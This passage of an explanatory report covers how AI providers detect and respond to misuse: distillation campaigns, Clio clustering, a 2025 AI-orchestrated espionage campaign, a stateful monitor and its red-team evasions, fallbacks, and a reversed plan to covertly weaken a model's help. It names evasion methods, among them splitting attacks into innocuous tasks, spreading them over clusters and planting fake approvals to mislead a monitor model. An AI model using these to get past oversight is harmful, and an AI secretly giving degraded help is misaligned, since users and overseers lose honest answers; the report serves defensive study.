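| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
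| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services, which open large numbers of accounts and resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

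The average was 16,000,000/24,000, or about 667 exchanges per account. If the traffic had been evenly distributed, no account would have reached a limit of 1,000 exchanges. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the overall period, but if all of this had happened in 30 days, each account would have sent about 22 exchanges a day, which is unremarkable for someone who uses Claude at work. Together, the accounts would have sent about 533,000 a day, which would be more than a hundred times the usual total if Claude normally received a few thousand requests a day for the same narrow kind of task.

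Usage varied widely around the average, however. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, presumably fewer than 1,000, so they must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each. A limit of 1,000 exchanges per account would have affected them, but Moonshot could have got around it by opening more accounts. To send *T* exchanges under a limit of *L* per account, an attacker needs *T*/*L* accounts, or 3,400 in this case. A limit therefore makes a campaign more expensive, and how much more depends on the price of a fraudulent account.

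To measure the total activity across coordinated accounts, the provider has to know which accounts to add together. Anthropic describes a prompt asking the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Thousands of honest customers might write something similar. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of one such prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same ability.

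DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, so an operator that investigated only the largest increases in traffic could easily have missed it. The shared payments and timing were probably more useful than the volume for detecting it.

### How strong the attribution is

Anthropic states that it identified each company with high confidence, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. But the evidence comes from Anthropic, which has described it without publishing the logs. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because the three companies are its competitors and it used the same announcement to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

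The evidence that the accounts worked together seems stronger than the evidence about who controlled them. Shared payment cards and network addresses may only identify the proxy service, which can have several customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that some accounts used by Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen models, also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The case against a particular company therefore depends heavily on metadata that Anthropic says led to that company's staff, which outsiders can't check.

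China answered a US government accusation against Moonshot AI in July by insisting that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that outside researchers thought the accusation lacked evidence, and that some pointed to technical innovations in Moonshot's model Kimi K3.

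*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quoted Tian Feng, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian formerly led a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused too. None of these replies comes from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax, and none addresses the metadata.

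The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory of September 2026 supports Anthropic's general claim. It accuses six companies, including all three from the February announcement, of distilling American models since at least late 2024. The agencies may have relied partly on data from the American companies, so the advisory may not be independent confirmation. Some of its dates are also doubtful. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until late September 2025.

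The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about 25 days when Shen's article about K3 appeared on July 23. Moonshot could have added the data late in training, but it would have had to work quickly.

### Later campaigns

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote to US senators about a larger campaign. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reports that Anthropic attributed 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June to Alibaba's Qwen lab. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) carried Reuters' account of the same letter. By September, Anthropic was attributing to Alibaba over 151 million exchanges between May and July. The two periods overlap, so the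 totals can't be added together.

The September report gives enough detail to compare how heavily different campaigns used their accounts. The averages below are approximate because Anthropic rounded most of its figures.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February announcement | 16 million | 24,000 | 667 | Unknown |
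| Alibaba, April to June | 29 million | 25,000 | 1,160 | Unknown |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 857 | 857 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 267 | 13 |
| Moonshot, customer requests over ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |

On the busiest day of the Alibaba campaign, each account averaged one exchange every 100 seconds for 24 hours. A daily limit on each account could catch that, but it would miss the Moonshot campaign, where accounts averaged fewer than six requests a day.

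Moonshot's requests would also have been hard to recognize by their content. According to Anthropic, Moonshot was secretly forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude, showing the customers Claude's answers and saving at least some of the exchanges for training. The prompts came from real people with different problems, so there was no reason for them to share a template or a subject. Detection would therefore have to rely mainly on signals from accounts and networks.

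Anthropic now tries to identify the organization behind a group of accounts before acting, instead of banning accounts one at a time. This seems sensible, because Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000. This approach also makes grouping mistakes more serious, because an account that the provider wrongly connects to a campaign could lose access along with the rest.

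### Clio: finding patterns without reading every conversation

An operator needs a way to group similar conversations without knowing their topics in advance to find a campaign by its content. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for this. The system, also called Clio, uses language models to sort large samples of conversations into topics, so that analysts can see what people are doing without reading the conversations.

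1. A model summarizes each conversation, for example by stating its topic. The system also records simple facts such as the language and the number of turns.
2. Another model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. A method called k-means groups the embeddings into *k* clusters. It starts with *k* centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its conversations, and repeats until little changes.
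4. A model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and description.
5. The system arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, from broad subjects such as writing down to specific tasks, and displays them on a map.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, covering 10 million conversations a day would cost roughly $4,900 a day.

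Clio protects privacy in four ways. The model that writes the summaries has instructions to leave out private information, and so does the model that describes the clusters. Clio also discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, since a description of a tiny group could identify someone. Another step uses a model to audit the descriptions and remove clusters that still contain private details. The researchers found no clusters with private information in the output of a run on 5,000 conversations. They can't give a mathematical guarantee, though, because free text is too varied for the usual methods.

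Anthropic relaxes these protections when it uses Clio to look for abuse. It turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit, and a small number of authorized staff can trace results back to individual accounts. It does this because a rule that hides small groups of accounts will also hide small groups of attackers. With these protections relaxed, the strongest privacy claims about Clio apply to research on general use and not to enforcement.

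Tamkin and colleagues describe three kinds of abuse that the system found.

- Many automated accounts were asking for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together to produce spam.
- Many accounts were using one complicated prompt structure to produce sexually explicit role-play.
- Several accounts with heavy traffic turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

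In each case, staff reviewed the conversations before removing the accounts. Because Clio compares meaning, it grouped some requests that a search for matching text would have missed because of their format. The resellers' activity involved only a few accounts, so a minimum cluster size might well have hidden it.

Anthropic also used Clio when it expected unusual traffic. After it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, it looked for risks nobody had predicted by running Clio on conversations that used this ability. In the months before the 2024 US elections, it also ran Clio on conversations about politics and voting. Most of the election activity it removed was ordinary campaign material, which its rules prohibit. The number of political conversations would have risen before the election anyway, so Clio's clusters were probably much more informative than the increase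 in volume.

Clusters can also reveal the mistakes of monitors that read one conversation at a time. The researchers had a model score how concerning each conversation was, then compared each cluster's average score with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged its conversations. The correlation was 0.71. Where the two measures disagreed, the classifiers had often flagged harmless job applications and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which broke the rules.

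Clio finds patterns that recur across many conversations, so it will miss a single extreme case. It also analyses conversations only after they have taken place, and Anthropic doesn't act on its clusters until a person has investigated. By February 2026 Anthropic had added classifiers, behavioural fingerprinting and tools for detecting coordinated accounts in its API traffic, though it's unclear how much these draw on Clio.

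### The espionage campaign of 2025

Finding a spam network a few days late does little harm, but a delay can be much more harmful when the accounts are breaking into computers. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributes to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

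The group's software divided each operation into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The operators also claimed to work for cybersecurity companies that were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps.

The attackers sent thousands of requests at peak times, often several a second, which is too fast for a person. That speed stood out more in 2025 than it would now, because many ordinary programmers run agents that work just as quickly. Anthropic says it eventually detected the activity because it was sustained. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims.

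*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a case in which Anthropic had to combine evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic gives less detail about how it connected them, but it said afterwards that it was developing early detection for autonomous attacks and new ways to investigate distributed ones. Some intrusions had already succeeded, so an investigation that begins after the alarm is too late for some victims.

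### A monitor that remembers other accounts

Brown and colleagues built a monitor that makes these connections as requests arrive. They call it stateful because it keeps a record of earlier requests from all users and consults that record for each new request. It works in four steps.

1. A standard monitor reads the request and its conversation and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model converts the conversation into a list of numbers, *e*.
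3. The system compares *e* with the centre *c*ⱼ of every existing cluster by calculating the dot product *e* · *c*ⱼ, which is larger when the two are more alike. If the best match is close enough, the request joins that cluster and shifts its centre slightly. Otherwise it starts a new cluster.
4. If the request is fairly suspicious, or if its cluster has accumulated enough suspicious material, a second language model reads the request along with the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to refuse it.

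A cluster moves to the fourth step when it contains at least *k* entries that are suspicious enough and the *k* highest scores add up to more than a threshold. Suppose *k* = 3, the threshold is 1.5, and the standard monitor refuses only requests that score above 0.8. Three accounts send related requests that score 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. The standard monitor would allow all three, but their scores add up to 1.65, so the second model examines them together.

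A system like Clio would have to regroup all past conversations for each new request, which would be far too slow. Comparing the request with cluster centres takes much less computation. With a million past conversations in 10,000 clusters, the monitor makes 10,000 comparisons instead of a million. About 99% of requests took little longer than they would with a standard monitor, and the rest had to wait for the second model.

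### How well it worked

To test the monitor on attacks spread over several accounts, the researchers had one model plan a hacking exercise and pass small pieces of it, described as routine engineering, to separate instances of GPT-5.2. The planning model solved 37% to 40% of a set of difficult exercises with this help and none without it. In an initial test, a standard monitor caught nearly all the attacks split up within one conversation but only 20% of those split across accounts.

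In the main test, they inserted these attacks into a stream of harmless conversations, mostly from coding agents. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and a harmless conversation counted as a false positive if the monitor refused anything in it.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
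| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The stateful monitor did better at both ratios. At the setting that caught 85.0% of campaigns, it also caught them sooner. On the study's measure of slow detections, detection took 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3%. The researchers counted a missed campaign as if detection had taken its entire length, so part of this difference arises because the standard monitor missed more campaigns.

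Counting a campaign as caught after one refusal is also a lenient test of detection, because an attacker whose tenth request is refused may already have what they needed from the first nine, or may send the tenth again from a new account.

### Whether the false positive rate is usable

A false positive rate of 1.47% is too high for a large provider that refuses requests automatically. With 10 million harmless conversations a day, the monitor would interrupt about 147,000 of them. Even if it also flagged every one of 1,000 attack conversations hidden in that traffic, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. By comparison, Anthropic's classifiers would have refused about 0.05% of queries in their test on live traffic. The 1.47% rate already includes a second, more careful check, which is the usual way to reduce false positives.

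The false positive rate might be lower on a general chat product, since the test traffic was largely programming, which resembles hacking more than requests for recipes do. The researchers also used a deliberately strict policy that prohibited exercises like those in security competitions. But attacks are probably much rarer in real traffic than one conversation in a hundred, and Brown and colleagues found that the monitor's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew. To catch about 85% of campaigns, it had to flag roughly 3% of harmless conversations when they outnumbered harmful ones 10 to 1, and 4.3% at 100 to 1.

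A large provider would want to know how many campaigns the monitor catches at a false positive rate of perhaps 0.01%. This experiment was too small to measure that. One of its streams contained 27,200 harmless conversations, and at that rate the monitor would flag only about three of them.

The monitor looks more practical for a smaller service, or for a group of users with access to especially dangerous capabilities. A security product with 5,000 conversations a day would get about 74 false alarms, which a few reviewers could handle if the monitor alerted them instead of refusing requests.

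### Attackers reuse what works

The researchers also had six people attack successive versions of the monitor for two months. They produced more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user identities. They could see the suspicion scores and the cluster each request had joined, which real attackers normally couldn't.

The researchers found two weaknesses. First, attackers could rename files or change their vocabulary to spread one campaign over several neighbouring clusters, so that no cluster accumulated enough evidence. To fix this, the researchers let a request match a set of related clusters. Second, ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and caused false alarms, so the final version removes duplicates and shows the second model only the most suspicious entries.

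Some attackers planted text to mislead the second model, such as fake approvals. The monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions (82%). Any monitor built on a language model can be misled this way, because the evidence it reads is text that the attacker wrote.

The researchers designed the monitor for attacks divided among accounts, but to their surprise it also caught ordinary jailbreaks. People looking for a working jailbreak tend to send variations of the same text, even after they switch accounts. A hash would miss these variations, but they collect in one cluster when embedded because an embedding changes only a little when the wording does. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early on and then levelled off as the conversation grew.

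The same method can be unfair to innocent users. If a campaign is exploiting a newly discovered vulnerability, a system administrator who asks how to repair it may be placed in the same cluster as the attackers, whose requests will then make the administrator's look more suspicious. The second model is instructed not to refuse a request merely because it mentions vulnerabilities, which should help, but the false positive rate suggests that this doesn't always work. The monitor also has to store and compare conversations from many customers, which conflicts with zero data retention.

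A provider can cluster only the requests it receives. Anthropic describes a campaign in which Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, collected another American company's answers to security exercises and used Claude mainly to grade them, so neither American company's traffic contained the whole campaign. For this reason, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and resellers compare activity, and Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other AI companies. Sharing network addresses and account patterns is probably easier than sharing prompts, but it would help less with a campaign that the companies could recognize only by reading the requests together.

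## Review, suspension and fallback after an alert

When a monitor flags a request, the provider must choose a response, knowing that most flags in ordinary traffic may be false. The harm from a false flag depends on that response. An unnecessary log entry hurts almost nobody, but wrongly suspending a shop's access takes away an assistant that thousands of its customers may use.

### The range of responses

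The table runs from responses that affect one request to those that affect everyone.

| Response | Evidence it needs | Who bears the cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alert | Any score above a low threshold | Almost nobody, though the company keeps more data about the user |
| Have a person review it | A score high enough to justify the reviewer's time | The user, who loses some privacy, and anyone whose case waits behind this one |
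| Block the request | Good evidence about this request | One user, who gets no answer |
| Answer with another model | Weaker evidence about this request | One user, who may get a worse answer |
| Limit or suspend the user | Repeated flags, preferably with human review | One user, including in harmless work |
| Suspend the customer | Evidence against the customer, or no way to tell its users apart | Everyone who uses the customer's product |
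| Change the classifier | Tests on many labeled requests, harmful and harmless | Everyone who sends similar requests |

Providers usually combine several of these responses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers a coding model that the company treated as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability, because it couldn't rule out that the model could automate serious attacks. A fast classifier flags text related to cybersecurity, and a second, reasoning model assigns that text to a category in OpenAI's policy. Depending on the result, OpenAI may send the request to a weaker model, add a strike to the account or investigate further. People review some of the high-risk cases, and the company can then warn the user, restrict access to its most capable models, or suspend or ban the account.

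A single flag would be poor grounds for a ban. OpenAI tested the second model on deliberately difficult examples labeled by cybersecurity experts. It caught 88.8% of the answers it should have flagged, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were real violations. To find 100 real violations among answers like these, reviewers would have to read about 415 flagged ones. For users' prompts, recall was 77.8% and precision 37.1%. OpenAI concedes that the extra review work can delay the detection of truly malicious people.

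Counting strikes over time gives stronger evidence but, like counting refusals per user, it also flags people doing legitimate security work. OpenAI therefore asks people who often use the riskier functions to verify their identity through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for approved defenders. Verification confirms users' identities but not their intentions, and OpenAI accepts that an attacker might pass it.

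Providers need to act against accounts as well as block bad requests, because blocks fail too often. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's second model and found six complete ones. The UK's AI Security Institute built another in about ten hours. That jailbreak got past the safeguards on 78% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 tries per request. OpenAI argued that users who succeed will still face detection and enforcement. This seems reasonable for a jailbreak that needs many tries, because the failures leave flags on the account, but it's less convincing for one that works at the first attempt.

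Changing the classifier makes sense when it makes the same mistake with many unrelated users, or when someone finds a bypass that others can copy. Anthropic tightened its cybersecurity safeguards this way after the Fable 5 bypass, and it loosened its biology classifier two months after the launch. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the rules that separate allowed from restricted biology, asked experts to comment, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. The retrained classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing.

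Anthropic also checked that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful requests, but did not report how many it misses. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from separating harmful from harmless requests more accurately and how much came from flagging requests less readily.

### How fallback differs from rollback

A fallback changes the model for one flagged request or user, while a rollback changes it for everyone. Suppose the coding assistant runs on Claude Opus 5.5 and one programmer asks it for an exploit, which is code that uses a vulnerability to break into a system. Anthropic may respond with a fallback, so that Opus 4.8 answers that programmer while everyone else stays on Opus 5.5. If the assistant's developer finds that Opus 5.5 keeps breaking customers' code, it can roll back by moving all of them to Opus 5.

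The fallback model needn't be an earlier version. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which users can choose when a safety check is slow, is from the same generation as the models it replaces. A fallback means that the request seems too risky for a model as capable as the new one, not that the new model is faulty. Switching models this way would do little about a poisoned model, which may misbehave on requests that no monitor flags.

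A wrong fallback is usually less bad for the user than a wrong refusal, so a provider can trigger fallback on weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls an answer from Opus 4.8, the weaker model, "a far better experience than an outright refusal". Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions going to Opus 4.8, and says the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. Most users were better off with the earlier release, though biologists who chose Fable 5 in June mostly got answers from Opus 4.8.

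### Anthropic's system

Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its newer models, and the response to a flag depends on the model and the subject. The table combines Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

| Model the user chose | Cybersecurity | Biology | Building frontier language models | Extracting the model's reasoning |
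|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 answers | No fallback; safeguards resemble Opus 4.8's | No fallback | Blocked |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | Blocked |
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | Blocked |

The rules depend on what each model can do. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 is nearly as good at finding vulnerabilities as Mythos 5, the company's strongest cybersecurity model at the time, but far worse at exploiting them. Users can therefore have Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities. The classifiers intervene when users ask for exploits, for penetration testing (trying to break into a system to test its defences) or for a search of compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers. In biology, Opus 5.5 is capable enough that Anthropic hands over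 requests in areas such as virology, toxicology and molecular design, but the model still answers questions about symptoms or lab results.

In Anthropic's apps, a fallback works as follows.

1. A classifier flags something the model has read. This can be the user's message, but also a file, a search result or the model's memory of earlier conversations.
2. The app runs the request again on the less capable model, in the same conversation.
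3. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
4. The less capable model handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Anthropic suggests editing the flagged message first.

The second model has its own safeguards and may also refuse. Users can turn off automatic switching. The conversation then pauses instead of switching, and they choose whether to reword the message or send it to the second model.

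Deployers who reach Claude through the API have to turn fallback on, or their users get only a refusal. They can let Anthropic choose the second model or list up to three of their own, which the API tries in order. If the second model is overloaded, or the deployer has used up its allowance for that model, the API returns the original refusal. An attacker could therefore use up the allowance by sending a burst of suspicious requests through a deployer's product, and innocent users flagged in the same period would get refusals.

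Anthropic treats attempts to extract reasoning differently. Its models reason privately before they answer, and a competitor could train its own model on that reasoning, a practice known as distillation. The classifiers block requests to repeat the reasoning word for word or write it to an outside file, but not ordinary questions such as "why did you do that?". When Fable 5 launched, Opus 4.8 answered requests flagged as distillation. Anthropic now blocks attempts to extract reasoning, presumably because Opus 4.8's reasoning would also be worth copying. Falling back to a weaker model limits the harm when the danger is what an answer enables someone to do, but it helps much less when the attacker wants a large quantity of good text.

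### Charging for refused requests

Anthropic charges for refusals in biology, frontier model development and reasoning extraction, even when the user receives no text. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

Charging for refused prompts makes it more expensive to search for a jailbreak. Someone who automates the search may send thousands of variations and expect nearly all of them to fail, which costs almost nothing if failures are free. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 100,000 refused prompts of 2,000 tokens each would cost $2,000. An innocent user would pay two cents if one prompt of that length were refused by mistake. The charge could be more annoying for someone running an agent, because a refused request that carries 300,000 tokens of earlier work would cost $3 before any discount for stored text.

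A charge of $2,000 might discourage a hobbyist but not a company trying to copy Claude, let alone a government. Attackers who probe the cybersecurity classifier pay nothing for attempts that it blocks at the start, although those attempts still count towards their rate limits.

If a fallback follows a refusal that Anthropic charges for, the customer pays for both the refused attempt and the second model's answer. Anthropic credits the customer for part of the cost of having the second model reprocess the conversation.

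### OpenAI's rerouting in early 2026

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, it used GPT-5.2 to handle traffic that its classifiers flagged as high risk. In some cases this fallback applied to a whole account, so a flagged developer could lose the newer model for harmless work too. Affected users could regain access by verifying their identity.

A week later, a developer on a paid plan noticed that the model had become slower and seemed different. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, the developer said that detailed logs showed GPT-5.2 had written the response. The problem later came back even though the developer had verified their identity. In the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* on OpenAI's forum, another user accused the company of taking access away "with false triggers about cybersecurity".

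OpenAI confirmed much of this on its page about the safeguards. It said that legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, might occasionally trigger them. At first, only a test version of its command-line tool notified users of the switch, and OpenAI promised to add a notice to its other products within days. Until then, many users could discover the switch only from their logs. OpenAI also said it planned to check individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases. A software fault may have caused some of the February flags, so they aren't a reliable guide to how often the classifier itself was wrong.

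Complaints continued after the notices arrived. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) collected reports from OpenAI's public issue tracker, where developers described being flagged during a machine learning competition and while reorganizing a user interface. OpenAI's staff replied that the second report would help them tune the classifier. In August, *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) listed further reports in which words such as "token", "secrets" or "scan" seemed to trigger a flag. Some users said the flag persisted in unrelated sessions and that logging out didn't clear it. The verification process also failed at times for people who needed it to regain access.

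These reports show that false positives happened over at least six months, but not how common they were. People with a working account have no reason to complain. Users who blame particular words are guessing, because they can't see how the classifier reached its decision. OpenAI expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no number.

OpenAI's rules for GPT-5.6, a later model, are gentler. Flagged requests to certain versions wait for an additional check, and the user can retry on GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI promises that this control won't switch models without telling the user. Restrictions can still apply at the account level, however. After many risky requests, everything the user sends to those versions can be subject to the check for a period, including unrelated questions. New risky activity extends this period, and marking an answer as a mistake doesn't end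 it.

When a legitimate request fails, OpenAI advises the user to narrow it, emphasize defence and leave out unnecessary detail. It adds that rewording doesn't change whether a request is allowed. The advice is sensible, but attackers can follow it just as easily.

### One user or the whole customer

OpenAI uses different safeguards in its API and its coding product. The API rules now cover GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical", a level above "High". If suspicious activity in a customer's traffic passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may revoke access to these models for seven days. Customers who think this is a mistake can ask support to restore access sooner.

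Deployers can attach a safety identifier, a scrambled username, to each request. If each user has a unique identifier, OpenAI may revoke access for just the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may revoke access for the entire organization.

Suppose a security company has 5,000 users, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per month of wrongly crossing the threshold. With identifiers, one user would wrongly lose access every two months on average. Without them, if a single user's activity is enough to suspend the company, there is about a 39% chance each month that all 5,000 lose access. The average number of users affected per month rises from 0.5 to nearly 2,000. A malicious user could also get the company suspended on purpose by signing up for its product and sending obviously suspicious requests.

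For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI may also block individual suspicious requests, presumably because it can't store the text to examine later. The thresholds still apply, and the customer can lose access for one identifier or for the whole organization.

Customers whose conversations aren't stored gain privacy but probably get more mistaken blocks. They may also find a mistake harder to contest, since the provider has no record to check. Anthropic allows zero data retention for Opus 5 but not for Fable 5, partly because stored traffic helps it find and reduce false positives.

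### Restrictions that users can't see

The strongest objections to a fallback came when Anthropic planned to hide one of its restrictions from users. In Fable 5's system card, a 319-page safety document, Anthropic disclosed that the model would give deliberately weaker help with some frontier AI development without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers protested within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage".

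Anthropic initially defended the restriction as a way to avoid helping those most willing to break its terms. There is a good argument for secrecy, because attackers who see a notice know their wording triggered a classifier and can keep changing it until the notice stops appearing. But an honest researcher who gets a weakened answer without being told may trust it, or spend days looking for the fault in their own work. A deployer also can't count false positives that leave no trace.

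By the day after the launch, Anthropic had apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and agreed to make the restriction visible. Flagged requests in this category now fall back openly to Opus 5. The company had estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. In a service with 10 million requests a day, that would be 3,000 requests, and the people who sent them would have had no way of knowing they were affected.

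### How often fallbacks occur

Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback, but independent testers saw higher rates. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

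These figures are consistent because benchmarks contain far more difficult science than ordinary use does, and a user who never asks about biology or security may never see a fallback. An average across all users is therefore a poor predictor of the fallback rate for a particular deployer. A deployer can get a better estimate by running a sample of the product's own traffic through the model and counting the fallbacks.

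Fallbacks also make test scores harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis included Opus 4.8's answers in Fable 5's score, so that score measures a mix of two models. Vals AI published two scores. One includes the fallback answers and is closer to what someone with fallback turned on would experience. The other counts every refusal as a failure and is more relevant to a deployer who has left fallback off.

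The August change to Fable 5's biology classifier reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic also expected Opus 5's cybersecurity classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Neither figure gives a new overall rate. If 5% of Fable 5 sessions had contained a fallback and biology had caused half of them, the August change would have lowered the total to about 2.9% of sessions, but Anthropic didn't publish biology's share. Anthropic later reported that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, though its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

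### When a company must report an incident

Detecting misuse doesn't by itself create a duty to report it under the two main state laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

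The law defines four kinds of incident:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its own developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

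New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses a similar definition but shortens the normal deadline to 72 hours.

A provider that catches someone writing malware and bans the account therefore does not have to report it under either law, unless the misuse also led to harm on this scale. Even the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025 would probably not have qualified if the laws had been in force, because Anthropic described successful intrusions but no deaths and no damage near $1 billion.

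## Model versions and how a rollback is carried out

If the product has started to behave badly, suspending an attacker or answering one risky request with a fallback model doesn't help other users. The company may then want to return to an earlier version. This is harder than replacing the model alone, because a version has many other parts.

### What makes up a version

A version here means everything that shapes the product's behaviour, including the model's weights, the system prompt and any classifiers. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that the model learned in training. The same weights can produce quite different behaviour with another system prompt or a stricter classifier, so this definition is broader than the common one, which covers only the weights.

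| Part | Example of a change | What to keep for a rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training on users' feedback | The old weights, or access to the old snapshot |
| System prompt | A new limit on the length of answers | A dated copy of the text |
| Classifiers and thresholds | A stricter cybersecurity classifier | The old classifier and its threshold |
| Tools | Permission to send email | The old tool descriptions and code |
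| Retrieval data (documents the product looks up) | A new batch of product reviews | A dated copy of the collection |
| Settings | Less reasoning before each answer | The old values |
| Serving software (the programs that run the model) | New code for choosing the next token | The old build |

No single company controls all of these. If the coding assistant runs on Claude, Anthropic controls the weights, its own classifiers and the serving software, while the assistant's developer controls the prompt, the tools, the documents and most of the settings. Each company can restore only the parts it controls, so Anthropic can't restore a prompt that the developer has overwritten.

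Even if each of the seven parts had only an old and a new version, they could combine in 128 ways, and a company will have tested very few of them. Suppose the company switches to a new model and installs a prompt written for it on the same day. Restoring only the old model would pair it with the new prompt, a combination that has never run. It is safer to record which parts ran together and restore them as a set.

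### Snapshots, aliases and pinning

A deployer's requests can name either a snapshot or an alias. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI pointed the alias `chat-latest` at a newer model four times between June and November 2026. OpenAI recommends using one of its main models in live products instead.

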